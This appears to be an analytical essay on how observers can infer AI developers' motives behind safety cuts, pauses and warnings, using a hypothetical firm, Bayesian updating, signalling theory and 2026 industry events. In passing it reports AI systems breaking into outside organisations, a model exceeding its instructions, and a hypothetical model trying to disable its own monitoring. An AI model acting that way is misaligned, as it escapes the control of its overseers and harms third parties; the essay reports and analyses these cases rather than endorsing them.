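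This tendency may be fairly easy to weaken. In another sample of 331 Democrats and Republicans, Waytz and colleagues offered some participants money for judging the other party accurately. Participants without the offer rated the other party's hatred at 5.27 and its love at 3.89, while those with the offer rated them at 4.35 and 4.70. The offer may have made them think harder, or they may have merely guessed which answer would pay. *Correspondence Bias*, a later paper than Gilbert and Malone's similarly titled one, reports that making information about the situation easier to process helps the people most prone to the error. That is a good reason to keep a column in the log for what rivals were doing.

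### Six tests

The table gives the conduct that each explanation predicts in six kinds of comparison. The predictions are tendencies, and all six tests can mislead.

| Test | Indifference | Competitive pressure | Perceived threat | Low risk belief | Disorganisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precautions that cost no speed | Skips many | Takes most | Takes most | Skips those against dangers it doubts | Misses some at random |
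| Conduct when pressure falls | Large gap in precautions remains | Most of the gap closes | Most of the gap closes if the feared rival slows too | Large gap remains | No pattern |
| Conduct when ahead | Little better | Better | Better, unless the feared rival is close behind | Little better | No pattern |
| Which rival is close | Matters little | Any rival that could take its customers | The feared rival above all | Matters little | Doesn't matter |
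| New evidence of risk to others | Little response | Some response, limited by what rivals do | Some response, limited by fear of the rival | Clear response | Slow or patchy response |
| Comparison with peers under equal pressure | Less careful | About as careful | Less careful than peers without the fear | Less careful than peers that expect more harm | Better or worse by chance |

Precautions that take money or effort but don't slow a company down help separate indifference from the explanations that involve rivals. A company that cared about the public but had to hurry would normally still have published the system card that Larkfield left out. But a precaution can have less obvious drawbacks. A system card may show competitors how a model works or give somebody grounds to sue, and the only people able to write it may be busy with the launch. Also, skipping such precautions is stronger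 evidence of indifference than taking them is of concern, because an indifferent company can take easy precautions to protect its reputation.

To see what Larkfield does when pressure falls, an observer needs an event that Larkfield did not cause, such as a competitor's delay or a rule that binds every developer. As in the shortfall model, the amount of precaution still missing afterwards is more informative than the improvement. A company that has disbanded its testing team may need months to rebuild it, and could look indifferent in the meantime. If the pressure fell because of a new rule, the observer should look at precautions the rule doesn't require, because even an indifferent company will obey a rule to avoid a fine.

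A lead gives a developer time to be careful, so a company that cuts its safety tests while well ahead can't easily blame competitive pressure. However, the company may not know that it is ahead, or may know of a rival's unreleased model that outsiders don't. It may also have gained its lead by skipping precautions, in which case its carelessness while ahead reflects how it got there. Success also brings in money, which makes precautions easier to afford, so even a developer that is indifferent to safety may be careful when it is ahead.

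Perceived threat is the only one of the five explanations in which a rival's identity matters more than its strength. The best comparison is between two competitors that could take about the same number of customers from Larkfield, but its leaders say they fear only one. If Larkfield cuts its tests just as readily when either one is catching up, the stated fear probably isn't the reason. Such pairs are hard to find because the rival a company fears may also be its strongest commercial competitor. Leaders may also come to fear whichever company is catching up, so an observer should rely on what they said about each rival before it did.

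New evidence of danger is most useful when Larkfield's peers already knew it but Larkfield did not. Evidence that surprises everyone should make all developers more careful unless they are wholly indifferent, so a response to it doesn't show that Larkfield had underestimated the risk. The harm should also fall on outsiders, because a company that reacts quickly to a fault that could expose its own secrets is protecting itself. If the evidence is widely publicized, a company may respond to the publicity rather than the evidence.

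Kelley's consensus test here means comparing Larkfield with its peers. It is the easiest test to apply but perhaps also the easiest to misuse. Two companies that release models in the same month may be under very different pressure if one has cash for three years and the other for six months. Because there are only a handful of leading developers, one unusual company can also distort the comparison. Most importantly, similar conduct suggests a common cause without showing what it is. If every developer skips a precaution, they may all be under pressure or all be indifferent.

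### A race experiment

There is little direct evidence of how people behave in races of this kind. In an experiment Fernández Domingos and Han published in July 2026, each participant played a company racing one anonymous competitor for "technological supremacy". The main analysis covers 338 of the 471 people the researchers recruited online. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test.

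In every round, each player chose a safe move or a faster, unsafe one. If both played safe, they earned 1 unit each, and if both played unsafe, they earned 2 each. If only one played unsafe, that player earned 2.4 and the other 0.6. The race had a 20% chance of ending after the fifth round and after each later round. Whoever had gone further then received 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

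Unsafe moves also raised a player's own risk of a setback, which wiped out the player's earnings if they had won or tied. The risk equalled the share of the player's moves that were unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

These rules made even a small lead very valuable. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays safe, a player who makes a single unsafe move wins by half a step and, under the 90% ceiling, runs only a 10% risk of a setback. That player can expect about 99 units, compared with 59 when both players always play safe. So the experiment put people under strong competitive pressure from the start.

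Fernández Domingos and Han preregistered two hypotheses, one about the level of risk and one about players' taste for risk, and the data supported neither. From the second round on, players chose the unsafe move about 56% of the time under both the 60% and 90% risk ceilings. Their taste for risk, measured by a choice among six gambles, did not predict their choices.

The researchers added the 10% ceiling after seeing the first results. Players in that group chose unsafe moves 64% of the time, significantly more than the other two groups in a simple comparison. But the difference was not significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality and other characteristics. South Africans made up 69% of the 10% group and 23% of the 60% group, and the 10% group played later. The lower ceiling may have encouraged risk-taking, but the experiment is weak evidence that it did.

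The more interesting results came from exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns they had not committed to testing. In their main regressions, the odds of an unsafe move were roughly 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the opponent had just made one. In the statistical model they had registered in advance, the effect was smaller and narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.057).

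The evidence about falling behind is less robust, although it gave the paper its title. When both players had just played safe, each extra step of lead cut the odds of an unsafe move by about a quarter, so players who were behind took more risks. This effect was barely significant (p = 0.048) in one version of the analysis and not significant (p = 0.113) in a version that left out the player's opening move. When the player's own last move had been unsafe, the estimated effect was reversed, and leaders were slightly more likely to take risks. Winners also played unsafe more often than losers, as expected when unsafe moves are faster, but an observer could easily misread this as evidence that being ahead makes players take risks.

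This experiment gives some support to reciprocity, the idea that people take risks partly because a competitor has just done so. It is therefore worth checking whether Larkfield's cuts follow its rivals' cuts. Even if they do, that pattern would not prove competitive pressure. People may copy a rival because they assume it knows the risk is acceptable, or they may retaliate out of annoyance. Fernández Domingos and Han caution that their estimates don't isolate the causal effect of one move on the next.

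The experiment can't show how much competition contributes to risk-taking, because every participant had a competitor. It also can't separate the three main motives, because participants had no way to show indifference to other people's safety, and losing to their rival, an anonymous stranger, meant only losing a prize. The participants were individuals playing for a bonus of at most £5, whereas an AI company has a board, investors and staff who disagree, and it can lose billions of dollars.

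### Competition and safety in other industries

Studies of real companies avoid some of these problems, although they measure conduct rather than motives. Nancy Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, examined 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. Airlines with lower profits tended to have more accidents and incidents, especially among the smaller airlines. This fits the idea that companies short of money spend less on safety. But bad management could cause both losses and accidents, and an airline can lose money for reasons unrelated to competition, such as the price of fuel.

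Vehicle inspection is a closer match for competitive pressure. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce, Snyder and Toffel, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests at more than 11,000 facilities. Facilities with more competitors passed more of the cars they tested, and were more likely to lose a customer whose car they failed. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the exhaust affects other people. A garage that applies the rules strictly therefore loses business to one that doesn't, whatever its owner thinks about pollution.

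Nuclear power gives a different result. When American states opened their electricity markets to competition, utilities sold about half of the country's commercial reactors to independent power producers, which had more to gain from running them profitably. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared reactors that were sold with those that were not, and found that safety did not deteriorate after the sales and improved on some measures. A likely reason is that a reactor earns nothing while it is shut down for repairs, so an owner that wants to sell more electricity has a reason to prevent faults. The federal safety regulator also continued to inspect the plants.

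These studies measure three different kinds of pressure (low profits, a larger number of competitors and a change of owner). But the contrast between garages and reactors suggests that competition is most likely to erode safety when customers prefer the less safe service and strangers bear the harm, and least likely to do so when a fault would stop the company earning money.

AI developers face both situations. A model that gives wrong answers or breaks down loses customers, so competition may make Larkfield test for those faults more carefully. A model that helps a criminal attack other people's computers may lose it no customers. Competition is therefore a more plausible explanation for missing misuse tests than for missing reliability tests. If Larkfield has neglected both, an observer should consider disorganisation, or a launch so rushed that the company sacrificed its own interests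 too.

### Combining the evidence

An observer can combine the results of several tests using Bayes's rule. The observer gives each explanation a starting probability, multiplies it by how probable the evidence would be if that explanation were true, and rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Suppose an observer considers only indifference, competitive pressure and perceived threat, and starts with probabilities of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2. In March, Larkfield releases its model without a system card. The observer thinks an indifferent developer would skip such an easy precaution 60% of the time, and a developer acting from pressure or threat would skip it 20% of the time. Multiplying each starting probability by the matching rate gives 0.18, 0.10 and 0.04, which add up to 0.32. Dividing each by 0.32 gives 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, so indifference is now the most probable explanation.

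By autumn, Larkfield is well ahead of its competitors and has gone back to eight weeks of testing. The observer puts the likelihood of this improvement at 0.2 under indifference, 0.6 under pressure and 0.5 under threat.

| | Indifference | Competitive pressure | Perceived threat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting probability | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| Likelihood of skipping the card | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
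| Probability after the skipped card | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Likelihood of better conduct when ahead | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Probability after both | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.17 |

After both pieces of evidence, the observer's view is almost back where it started. A likelihood ratio measures how much more probable a piece of evidence is under one explanation than under another. For indifference compared with pressure, the ratio is 3 for the missing card and 1/3 for the improvement, so the two cancel out. An observer who stopped looking in March would have been left with a much worse opinion of Larkfield.

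Every number in this example is invented, and small changes to them can reverse the conclusion. A company with a comfortable lead has room to look after its reputation, so the observer might reasonably put the likelihood that an indifferent leader improves at 0.4 instead of 0.2. The probability of indifference is then 0.47 and that of pressure 0.39. Alternatively, the staff who write system cards may have been busy with the launch, which could raise the likelihood of skipping the card under pressure from 0.2 to 0.4. With the other numbers as in the table, the probability of pressure is then 0.68 and that of indifference 0.20. Nobody has counted how often indifferent developers publish system cards, so there is no data to show which estimates are right.

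Counting the same evidence twice distorts the estimate even more. Suppose two newspapers report the missing card, and the observer treats the reports as separate evidence. The second report raises the probability of indifference from 0.56 to 0.79, and a third would raise it to 0.92, although Larkfield has skipped only one card. Even after the observer accounts for the autumn improvement, the probability is 0.57, compared with 0.31 if the card is counted once.

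Double counting is harder to notice when different events have the same cause. If Larkfield's lawyers told the company to publish nothing about the new model, it might withhold the system card, a safety blog post and a summary of outside tests in the same week. Once the observer knows about the missing card, the other omissions are nearly certain under any explanation, so their likelihood ratios are close to 1 and they should hardly change the result. The six tests can also overlap. If Larkfield is ahead because a rival postponed its launch, Larkfield's return to eight weeks of testing is one observation, even though it appears to pass two tests.

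The example also leaves out low risk belief and disorganisation, in effect giving them a probability of zero. Suppose the observer gives each a starting probability of 0.1 and reduces the other three in proportion, to 0.24, 0.40 and 0.16. Suppose also that the likelihood of skipping the card is 0.5 under low risk belief and 0.6 under disorganisation, and that the likelihood of the later improvement is 0.2 and 0.3 respectively. The final probabilities are then 0.40 for pressure, 0.24 for indifference, 0.15 for disorganisation, 0.13 for threat and 0.08 for low risk belief. Pressure is still the most likely single explanation for Larkfield's conduct, but the other four together are now more likely.

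An observer can reduce these problems by writing down the likelihoods before learning what Larkfield did, much as Fernández Domingos and Han registered their hypotheses. The observer can also ask one person who trusts the company and one who doesn't to choose likelihoods separately, then repeat the calculation with each set. If the leading explanation changes, the evidence is too weak to choose between the explanations, even if each person's final figure looks precise.

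## Reading pauses, delays and warnings

An observer can also apply Bayes's rule to restraint. Suppose Larkfield postpones a release by six weeks and announces that its new model needs more safety work. The delay is good evidence of concern about the harm only if an indifferent company in Larkfield's place would probably not have paused. Whether such a company would pause depends on what it would lose and gain by doing so.

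### When a pause separates careful companies from indifferent ones

Suppose observers trust any company that pauses, and their trust is worth 10 to a company because it brings customers, recruits and friendlier regulators. Two companies, one careful and one indifferent to harm, would each lose 12 in sales by pausing. The careful company values the harm it prevents at 6, so its net loss is only 6, while the indifferent company loses the full 12. Only the careful company gains by pausing, so observers are right to trust the company that pauses.

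The careful company ends up 4 better off. A pause can be profitable and still show concern for others, though critics often treat a benefit like this as proof that the pause was insincere. The benefit weakens the evidence of concern only if it is large enough to cover an indifferent company's costs too.

Differences in wealth can also undermine it. If the careful company is short of money, the same lost sales may hurt it more, say by 18, leaving it with a net loss of 12, while a rich indifferent company may lose only 6.

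| Company | Cost of lost sales | Value it puts on the harm prevented | Net cost | Pauses if trust is worth 10 | Pauses if trust is worth 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 12 | 6 | 6 | Yes | Yes |
| Indifferent | 12 | 0 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Careful, short of money | 18 | 6 | 12 | No | Yes |
| Indifferent, rich | 6 | 0 | 6 | Yes | Yes |

If the choice is between the last two companies and trust is worth 10, only the indifferent one pauses, so observers trust the wrong company. If observers knew both companies' finances, they would stop rewarding the pause, and the indifferent company would have no reason to pause. But outsiders rarely know a private company's finances that well.

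In *Muddled Information* (2019), the economists Alex Frankel and Navin Kartik analyse signals from people who differ in their "natural action" and their "gaming ability". The natural action is what someone would do if nobody were judging them, and gaming ability is how easily they can improve on it to impress an observer. For a student taking an admissions test, the natural action is the score she would get without coaching, and her gaming ability depends on whether she can afford a coach. Frankel and Kartik show that as the stakes rise, observers learn less about natural actions and more about gaming ability. The last column of the table shows an extreme case, in which trust is worth 15, all four companies pause, and observers learn nothing about which of them care.

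Restraint therefore tends to be most informative about motives when few people are watching and little depends on their opinion. This makes it harder to infer AI developers' motives from what they did in late 2026, when their reputations mattered more than ever.

### GPT-4 and Claude

An earlier comparison comes from CSET's *Decoding Intentions* (2023), which sets out four kinds of costly signal: tying hands, sunk costs, installment costs and reducible costs. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026) traces this classification to a 2021 work by Quek. One of CSET's case studies covers how companies released large language models.

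OpenAI published a system card with GPT-4 in March 2023. CSET's paper treated the card as a signal of care, but argued that it was overshadowed by OpenAI's release of ChatGPT four months earlier, which had set off a rush among competitors. The paper warned more generally that signals from one sender can contradict each other, as OpenAI's seem to have done. Anthropic had held back its model, Claude, until other companies had released similar products. The paper classed this delay as an installment cost, because Anthropic gave up possible revenue for as long as it waited.

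Helen Toner, who wrote the paper with Andrew Imbrie and Owen Daniels, sat on OpenAI's board. The New York Times reported that Altman complained to her that the paper criticised OpenAI while praising Anthropic, and told colleagues that it could damage OpenAI while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company. Toner defended it as an academic paper. Weeks later, in November 2023, the board dismissed Altman. He returned within days, and Toner left the board. Altman's reaction suggests that a reputation for restraint was already valuable in 2023, though far less so than three years later.

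Anthropic's early delay is fairly good evidence that the company was concerned for others in 2022, because it was small, needed money and had little public reputation to protect. It is weaker evidence about the company now. Patell and Guest point out that the standard theory of costly signals assumes a sender's type never changes, but decision-makers leave, and those who stay can change their aims. They call this the "type shift problem". They also describe a "power shift problem", in which a sacrifice that looks large today becomes trivial compared with what the sender could later gain by breaking its word. They are writing about whether the United States could reassure its adversaries, but both problems apply to a company that has grown from a start-up into one of the most valuable in the world.

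### OpenAI's pause and its shelved model

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* (30 November 2026), Altman and Brockman write that the company paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September to work on safety and security, "at a real competitive cost". They don't quantify it. The statement also supports their argument that developers need shared standards so that the more cautious ones don't lose out, and a larger sacrifice makes the case for those standards stronger.

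Outsiders can't watch a training run stop, but they know the pause came about two months after OpenAI announced that its AI had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Another escape could have brought lawsuits and new rules, so even a company that cared only about itself had a reason to stop and fix its security. As in Fudenberg and Koh's model, this kind of restraint shows that a company sees a danger to itself, but not necessarily that it cares about others.

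The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra is easier to check because anyone can see that the model isn't on sale. According to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*, OpenAI halted the rollout on 28 September after its own researchers raised safety concerns, and said it had to balance the model's capability against unauthorised behaviour. OpenAI presumably gave up some revenue, though outsiders don't know how much. But a model that exceeds its instructions could also harm the customers who pay for it, so competition alone may have been enough to keep it off the market.

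### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic delayed pretraining, the long and expensive first stage in which a model acquires its basic abilities from a large body of data. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that the company moved the start from November to January to protect the model's weights from theft and improve its alignment, meaning how closely its behaviour follows human intentions and values. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted the decision. The company had moved dozens of technical employees to safety and security projects before the announcement.

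Anthropic also restrained itself in smaller ways. IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work* reports that the company postponed the general release of some advanced models and limited internal use of another while it continued testing. For 14 days after training any model that advances its capabilities, the company will not use that model to help develop more powerful models.

Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial", because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic's lead were three months, the delay would use up nearly half of it. The net loss is probably less than six weeks, since smaller research projects continue during the delay. According to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026), Amodei acknowledges in his notes that they will recover some of the lost time, though by no means all.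 How much ground Anthropic loses also depends on what rivals do during the delay, and Google released four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November.

The delay is hard to check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the day pretraining starts. Anthropic alone decides when its safety work is good enough and which research counts as safety research exempt from the 14-day rule. Tech Trenches, a sceptical blog, nevertheless accepts that Anthropic moved something, because the company's October prospectus mentioned a recent decision to delay pretraining "for more than a month", and false statements to investors carry legal risk. An observer's log should therefore date the decision to October or earlier, when Anthropic was describing it to investors as a risk to its business.

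Outside evaluators working inside the company could confirm the dates. Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to give evaluators the same access as employees, but Mowshowitz judges in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that neither has fully done so, partly because they have trade secrets to protect.

The delay benefited Anthropic as well as the public, because better security protects its most valuable property from theft. Amodei also explains in his essay how responsible conduct helps a company recruit. He asks new employees who chose Anthropic because of one of its safety practices to tell the companies they turned down, and says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. This is part of his "race to the top", a strategy of making safety good for business. The better the strategy works, the more reason an indifferent company has to imitate a careful one, so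 it may improve companies' conduct while making their motives harder to infer.

An earlier delay may be better evidence because it was longer and seems to have brought Anthropic much less publicity than the later six-week one. Tech Trenches cites an October post in which Amodei wrote that Anthropic had held back its Mythos model from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". But the only estimate of the lost lead comes from Amodei, who was defending the company's record when he gave it.

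### OpenAI's essay and its perplexity figures

Altman and Brockman's essay proposes two principles. There should be limits on how much smarter than people AI systems become, which can rise as safety techniques improve, and developers should show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each threshold. They also say that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than build it in a way that surrenders human control, and that every leading developer should be willing to make this commitment. A company of any type would lose almost nothing by publishing these statements. They would constrain OpenAI only if outsiders could tell when it had violated them, and the essay doesn't specify any thresholds or what would count as surrendering control.

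Eight days earlier, OpenAI had given away more concrete information, its models' perplexity figures, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). A language model gives a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of one). Its loss, or log-perplexity, is the average of −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, so a lower loss means better prediction. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit*, the loss fell from about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 to 0.91 for GPT-4 and around 0.76 for a recent model. If these are natural logarithms, the typical probability (the geometric mean) given to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the recent model.

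Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, concedes that the figures give competitors a clearer picture of where the company stands. For example, Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reads them as showing that pretraining hardly improved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later, and that most of OpenAI's progress between them came from other methods. Pretraining then began to improve again with GPT-5.3. A rival deciding where to put its own researchers would want to know this. OpenAI can't take the information back, so the advantage it gave up is lost whether or not it keeps a promise.

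But the disclosure hurts OpenAI only if the figures are accurate, because false ones would not help its competitors. The figures come from OpenAI's private code, and the company admits that the sample is small. Mowshowitz notes that the company may not have corrected for a change in how its models divide text into tokens, and that the researcher Toby Ord suspects the shape of the graph is an artefact of the measurement. Mint's *Explained* adds that, as Pachocki acknowledges, the measure misses gains from chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model works through a problem in writing before it answers.

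As Zarkesh acknowledged, limits based on perplexity might also favour OpenAI, which has years of experience with the measure. Even so, publishing the figures seems better evidence of good faith than the essay is, because an indifferent company could have asked for common limits without showing its rivals anything.

### The sceptics' case

Critics have accused the companies of using safety to shut out competitors. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) quotes Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video start-up Argil, who argues that Amodei's proposed rules would let the established companies write the regulations and "close the club behind them". Amodei wants Congress to impose a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers use a new frontier model to build the next one. A company that already employs lawyers, evaluators and security staff could comply more easily than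 a newcomer. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes a similar complaint about "regulatory monopolies" from China's state-run Global Times. The start-up founder and the state newspaper both have interests of their own, but they could still be right about who would benefit.

Another accusation concerns share prices. Amodei published his first essay on pacing in September, about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and his second 11 days after trading began. Tech Trenches reports that the shares rose about 7% on the morning of the second essay, but index funds also had to buy them then, so it is unclear how much of the rise the essay caused. The company also kept releasing products, with Claude Opus 5.5 coming out ten days after the first essay and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 ten days before the offering.

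Sceptics can also point out that much of the restraint followed public embarrassment. KTVU lists break-ins by systems from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google that the companies disclosed between July and September. Google disclosed its break-ins in September, four months after they happened and only once the Wall Street Journal had asked about them. An indifferent company that had lost the public's confidence would also want to be seen slowing down.

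These accusations are strongest together, and they can hold even if nobody is lying about the danger. A sceptic only has to argue that an indifferent company in Anthropic's position would have done much the same: postponed a training run that no customer was waiting for, kept control of when it restarts, continued to sell its current models and asked for a law that binds its rivals. If so, the likelihood ratio is close to 1 and the delay shouldn't change anybody's opinion of the company.

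The timing supports this less well than it first appears. Publicity before a share offering could explain the September essay, but by 30 November Anthropic already had its $81 billion. The company still gains from a high share price, though less directly. Tech Trenches also complains that it has heard the same warnings since 2019. If that is true, they began before the share offering.

### Alexander's reply

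Alexander (2026) replied to the critics in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published in mid-October before the training delay became news. He gives three arguments against the theory that companies talk about catastrophe to advertise their products, distract from present harms or capture regulators.

Alexander begins with experts who don't work for the big companies. In a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers with papers at major AI conferences, most of them academics, over half put the chance that AI would cause human extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment at 10% or more, and 72% wanted more priority for safety research. Two of the three researchers known as the "godfathers of AI", Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, became public campaigners in 2023, Hinton after leaving Google. The third, Yann LeCun, runs an AI company worth $3 billion and says he isn't worried. Alexander also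 cites people who gave up money to speak, such as Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement clause although it could have cost him $2 million in shares. In signalling theory, his refusal is a strong costly signal of his own beliefs, because someone who thought the danger was invented would probably have signed.

This evidence makes it very unlikely that the companies made up the worry. People who fear AI may be more willing to answer such a survey, but that wouldn't affect the evidence from Hinton and Bengio. The evidence doesn't show that a company is sincere about any particular delay or proposed law, because a company can use a real danger to its own advantage.

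Alexander also argues that the leaders held these views before they had companies to promote. A 62-page record dated October 2013 shows Amodei debating strategy on the risks of superintelligence with Eliezer Yudkowsky and others, when he didn't work in technology. In a 2017 podcast, as an ordinary employee of OpenAI, he worried about an arms race in which companies neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate. These statements are close to the ideal that Frankel and Kartik's analysis suggests, because almost nobody was watching and Amodei had little to gain from them. They are strong evidence that he genuinely believes in the danger, but they can't show how much weight he gives it now against Anthropic's revenue.

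Amodei's early conviction also doesn't show that others in the industry who sign such warnings believe them. Alexander quotes a New Yorker account involving Page Hedley, whom Amodei hired in 2017 as OpenAI's policy and ethics adviser. Hedley presented a plan for a coalition of developers to prevent a race, and recalled that Brockman kept returning to the same questions: "So how do we raise more money? How do we win?" Nine years later, Brockman co-signed OpenAI's essay in favour of shared limits. He may have changed his mind, or Hedley, who was on the other side of the argument, may remember him unfairly.

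Alexander also argues that a corporate plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb", because it fits poorly with the pursuit of profit. Some details of Amodei's second essay support him. Under its proposals, regulators could block training and internal use as well as sales. Mowshowitz reports that Amodei also opposes a federal law that would stop states from going further, and says that complying with new rules shouldn't shield companies from lawsuits. A company that wanted regulation mainly for its own protection would probably seek both the federal law and the shield from lawsuits.

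The waiting period is more ambiguous. Every frontier developer would have to wait, so the leaders would keep roughly their present order, and Anthropic would lose less ground than if it alone delayed for as long. That would appeal both to a company trying to entrench its position and to one that sincerely wanted to slow down but feared losing its place. If competitive pressure is the explanation, we would expect the second kind of company to ask for this kind of law. Asking for regulation therefore doesn't distinguish between the two, but asking to remain open to lawsuits helps a little.

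The two sides are mostly arguing about different claims. Alexander presents evidence that Amodei and others believe what they say, and he is almost certainly right. The sceptics' best evidence is that the companies gave up too little through their restraint for it to prove anything, and they are partly right. Neither side has evidence of what Anthropic would have done in November if its leaders had believed the same things but expected no benefit from the delay.

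### Why rivals discount warnings

Rivals may doubt a sincere warning because they know a false one would help the sender. If Larkfield announces that its newest model tried to disable its own monitoring, competitors may suspect that it only wants to slow them down. *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), analyses this problem. In its model, two competing developers each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to start a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other.

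An example with invented numbers shows why a warning loses its force. Suppose the rival thinks there is a 20% chance that the danger is real. Larkfield would certainly warn it if the danger were real, but the rival suspects that Larkfield would send an equally alarming report half the time even if it weren't. In 100 such situations, the rival would receive 20 true warnings and 40 false ones, so a warning raises its estimate only to a third. If the rival needs at least an even chance before it pays for a safety project, it won't act on the warning, even when the danger is real.

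In the ICML model, a warning is most credible when rivals are close to verifying the evidence themselves, probably because exaggeration is then risky. Suppose Larkfield gains 4 from a successful exaggeration, because the rival loses time, but loses 10 in trust if the rival exposes it. Exaggerating then leaves Larkfield worse off on average once the chance of exposure passes about 29%. If the rival knows this, it can believe the warning before checking it. A rival whose models are a few months behind may soon see the same behaviour in them, so it is easier to convince than one that is years behind.

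Choosing the most frightening evidence can backfire, as it also does in the model. If Larkfield publishes five alarming transcripts, the rival can't tell whether they came from ten tests or ten thousand. When Anthropic disclosed in July 2026 that its systems had hacked three organisations, it also said it had reviewed 141,000 evaluation runs to find these cases. That made the warning less dramatic but easier to assess. OpenAI's perplexity figures are harder to assess because competitors can't run their own models on OpenAI's private code. An independent body that held a common set of test data could make such figures easier to check.

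The model's other main result is a "hysteresis trap", named for the tendency of a system to stay in one state after conditions have changed. Each developer fears losing its place in the race, so it demands very strong evidence before acting. As a result, even a compelling warning fails to produce a joint response. This resembles the low-trust zone in Fudenberg and Koh's work, except that here the developers are also uncertain about the danger.

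The reactions to Amodei's September essay partly fit the model. According to Alberto, the leaders of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported his call to slow down, and they can look for the same dangers in their own powerful models. China's leader, Xi Jinping, who is less able to check, dismissed it as a "Cold War playbook". But the rival executives might also support the call because they would benefit from the same rules, and Xi has strategic reasons to reject it whatever he believes about the risk. Google's later conduct is consistent with a hysteresis trap. Freedom Bunker reports that Google's Logan Kilpatrick said in September that the company was seeing "early signs of recursive self-improvement", the danger that Amodei wants to slow down. Within about two months, Google had released its four new frontier models.

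## Whose motive it is when the actor is a firm

Suppose three executives vote on whether Larkfield's new model gets two weeks of testing or eight, and all three choose two weeks, each from a different motive. The finance chief does so because the company needs the revenue. The chief executive fears what one particular rival will do if it wins. The head of research has read the early results and thinks the risk is small.

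If Larkfield decides by majority, it would have made the same cut even if any one of these motives had been absent. Without the need for revenue, the finance chief would have changed her vote, but the other two would still have won. So no single motive explains the cut. If the decision needs all three votes, however, removing any one motive would have prevented the cut, so each of them explains it. The executives' thinking is the same under both voting rules.

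The voting rule also affects remedies. Under majority voting, a government could give Larkfield a completely convincing assurance about the rival and see no change, because it would change only the chief executive's vote. An outsider might then wrongly conclude that nobody at Larkfield had ever feared the rival.

In models of technology races, each company has one set of aims, which avoids this difficulty. Larkfield's equation had one weight on harm and one estimate of that harm, but three executives may each weigh and estimate the harm differently. Philosophers have long disputed whether it makes sense to say that a company like Larkfield has a motive of its own.

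### Whether a company can have aims of its own

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can act for reasons of its own, which may differ from any employee's. A corporation has an internal decision structure, made up of a chart of who holds which position and rules for when a decision by those people counts as the company's. French held that the company acts for its own reasons when staff make decisions through this structure.

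List and Pettit (2011), in *Group agency*, also argue that corporate agents exist over and above their members, and claim that nothing mysterious follows from this. A voting paradox supports their view. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, illustrates the paradox with workers who own their company and are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy protection against electrocution. They agree to do so only if the danger is serious, the protection would work and each of them can bear the loss.

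| Worker | Serious danger? | Effective protection? | Bearable loss? | Give up the pay rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| B | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| C | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

If the workers vote on the last question, they unanimously keep the pay rise. If a chairperson takes a vote on each of the first three and then applies the agreed rule, they give it up, although every one of them opposes this. The majority's answers contradict each other even though each worker's answers are consistent. Pettit argues that a group with a purpose can't leave such contradictions unresolved for long, because neither its members nor outsiders would take it seriously. It therefore has to hold some positions that its members reject. He concludes that a group that keeps its judgments consistent over time and acts on them is an agent in its own right.

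Contradictions can also build up over several meetings. Suppose Larkfield's three directors vote on separate days to give every model eight weeks of testing, to launch on 17 March, and to let training run until 3 March. The first director opposes the longer training, the second opposes the launch date and the third opposes the eight weeks, so each motion passes two to one. If nobody reopens any of them, the testers get two weeks. Two of the three directors sincerely voted for eight weeks, but from outside the result looks like a decision to hurry.

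Even on Pettit's view, a corporate agent is unusual because it perceives and remembers only through its members, and its judgments are normally yes or no rather than matters of degree. Larkfield can officially hold that a model is safe enough to release without having any view of how likely harm is, even if everyone on its staff has one. An observer who says the company believes the risk is low is therefore making a vaguer claim than if they said the same of a person.

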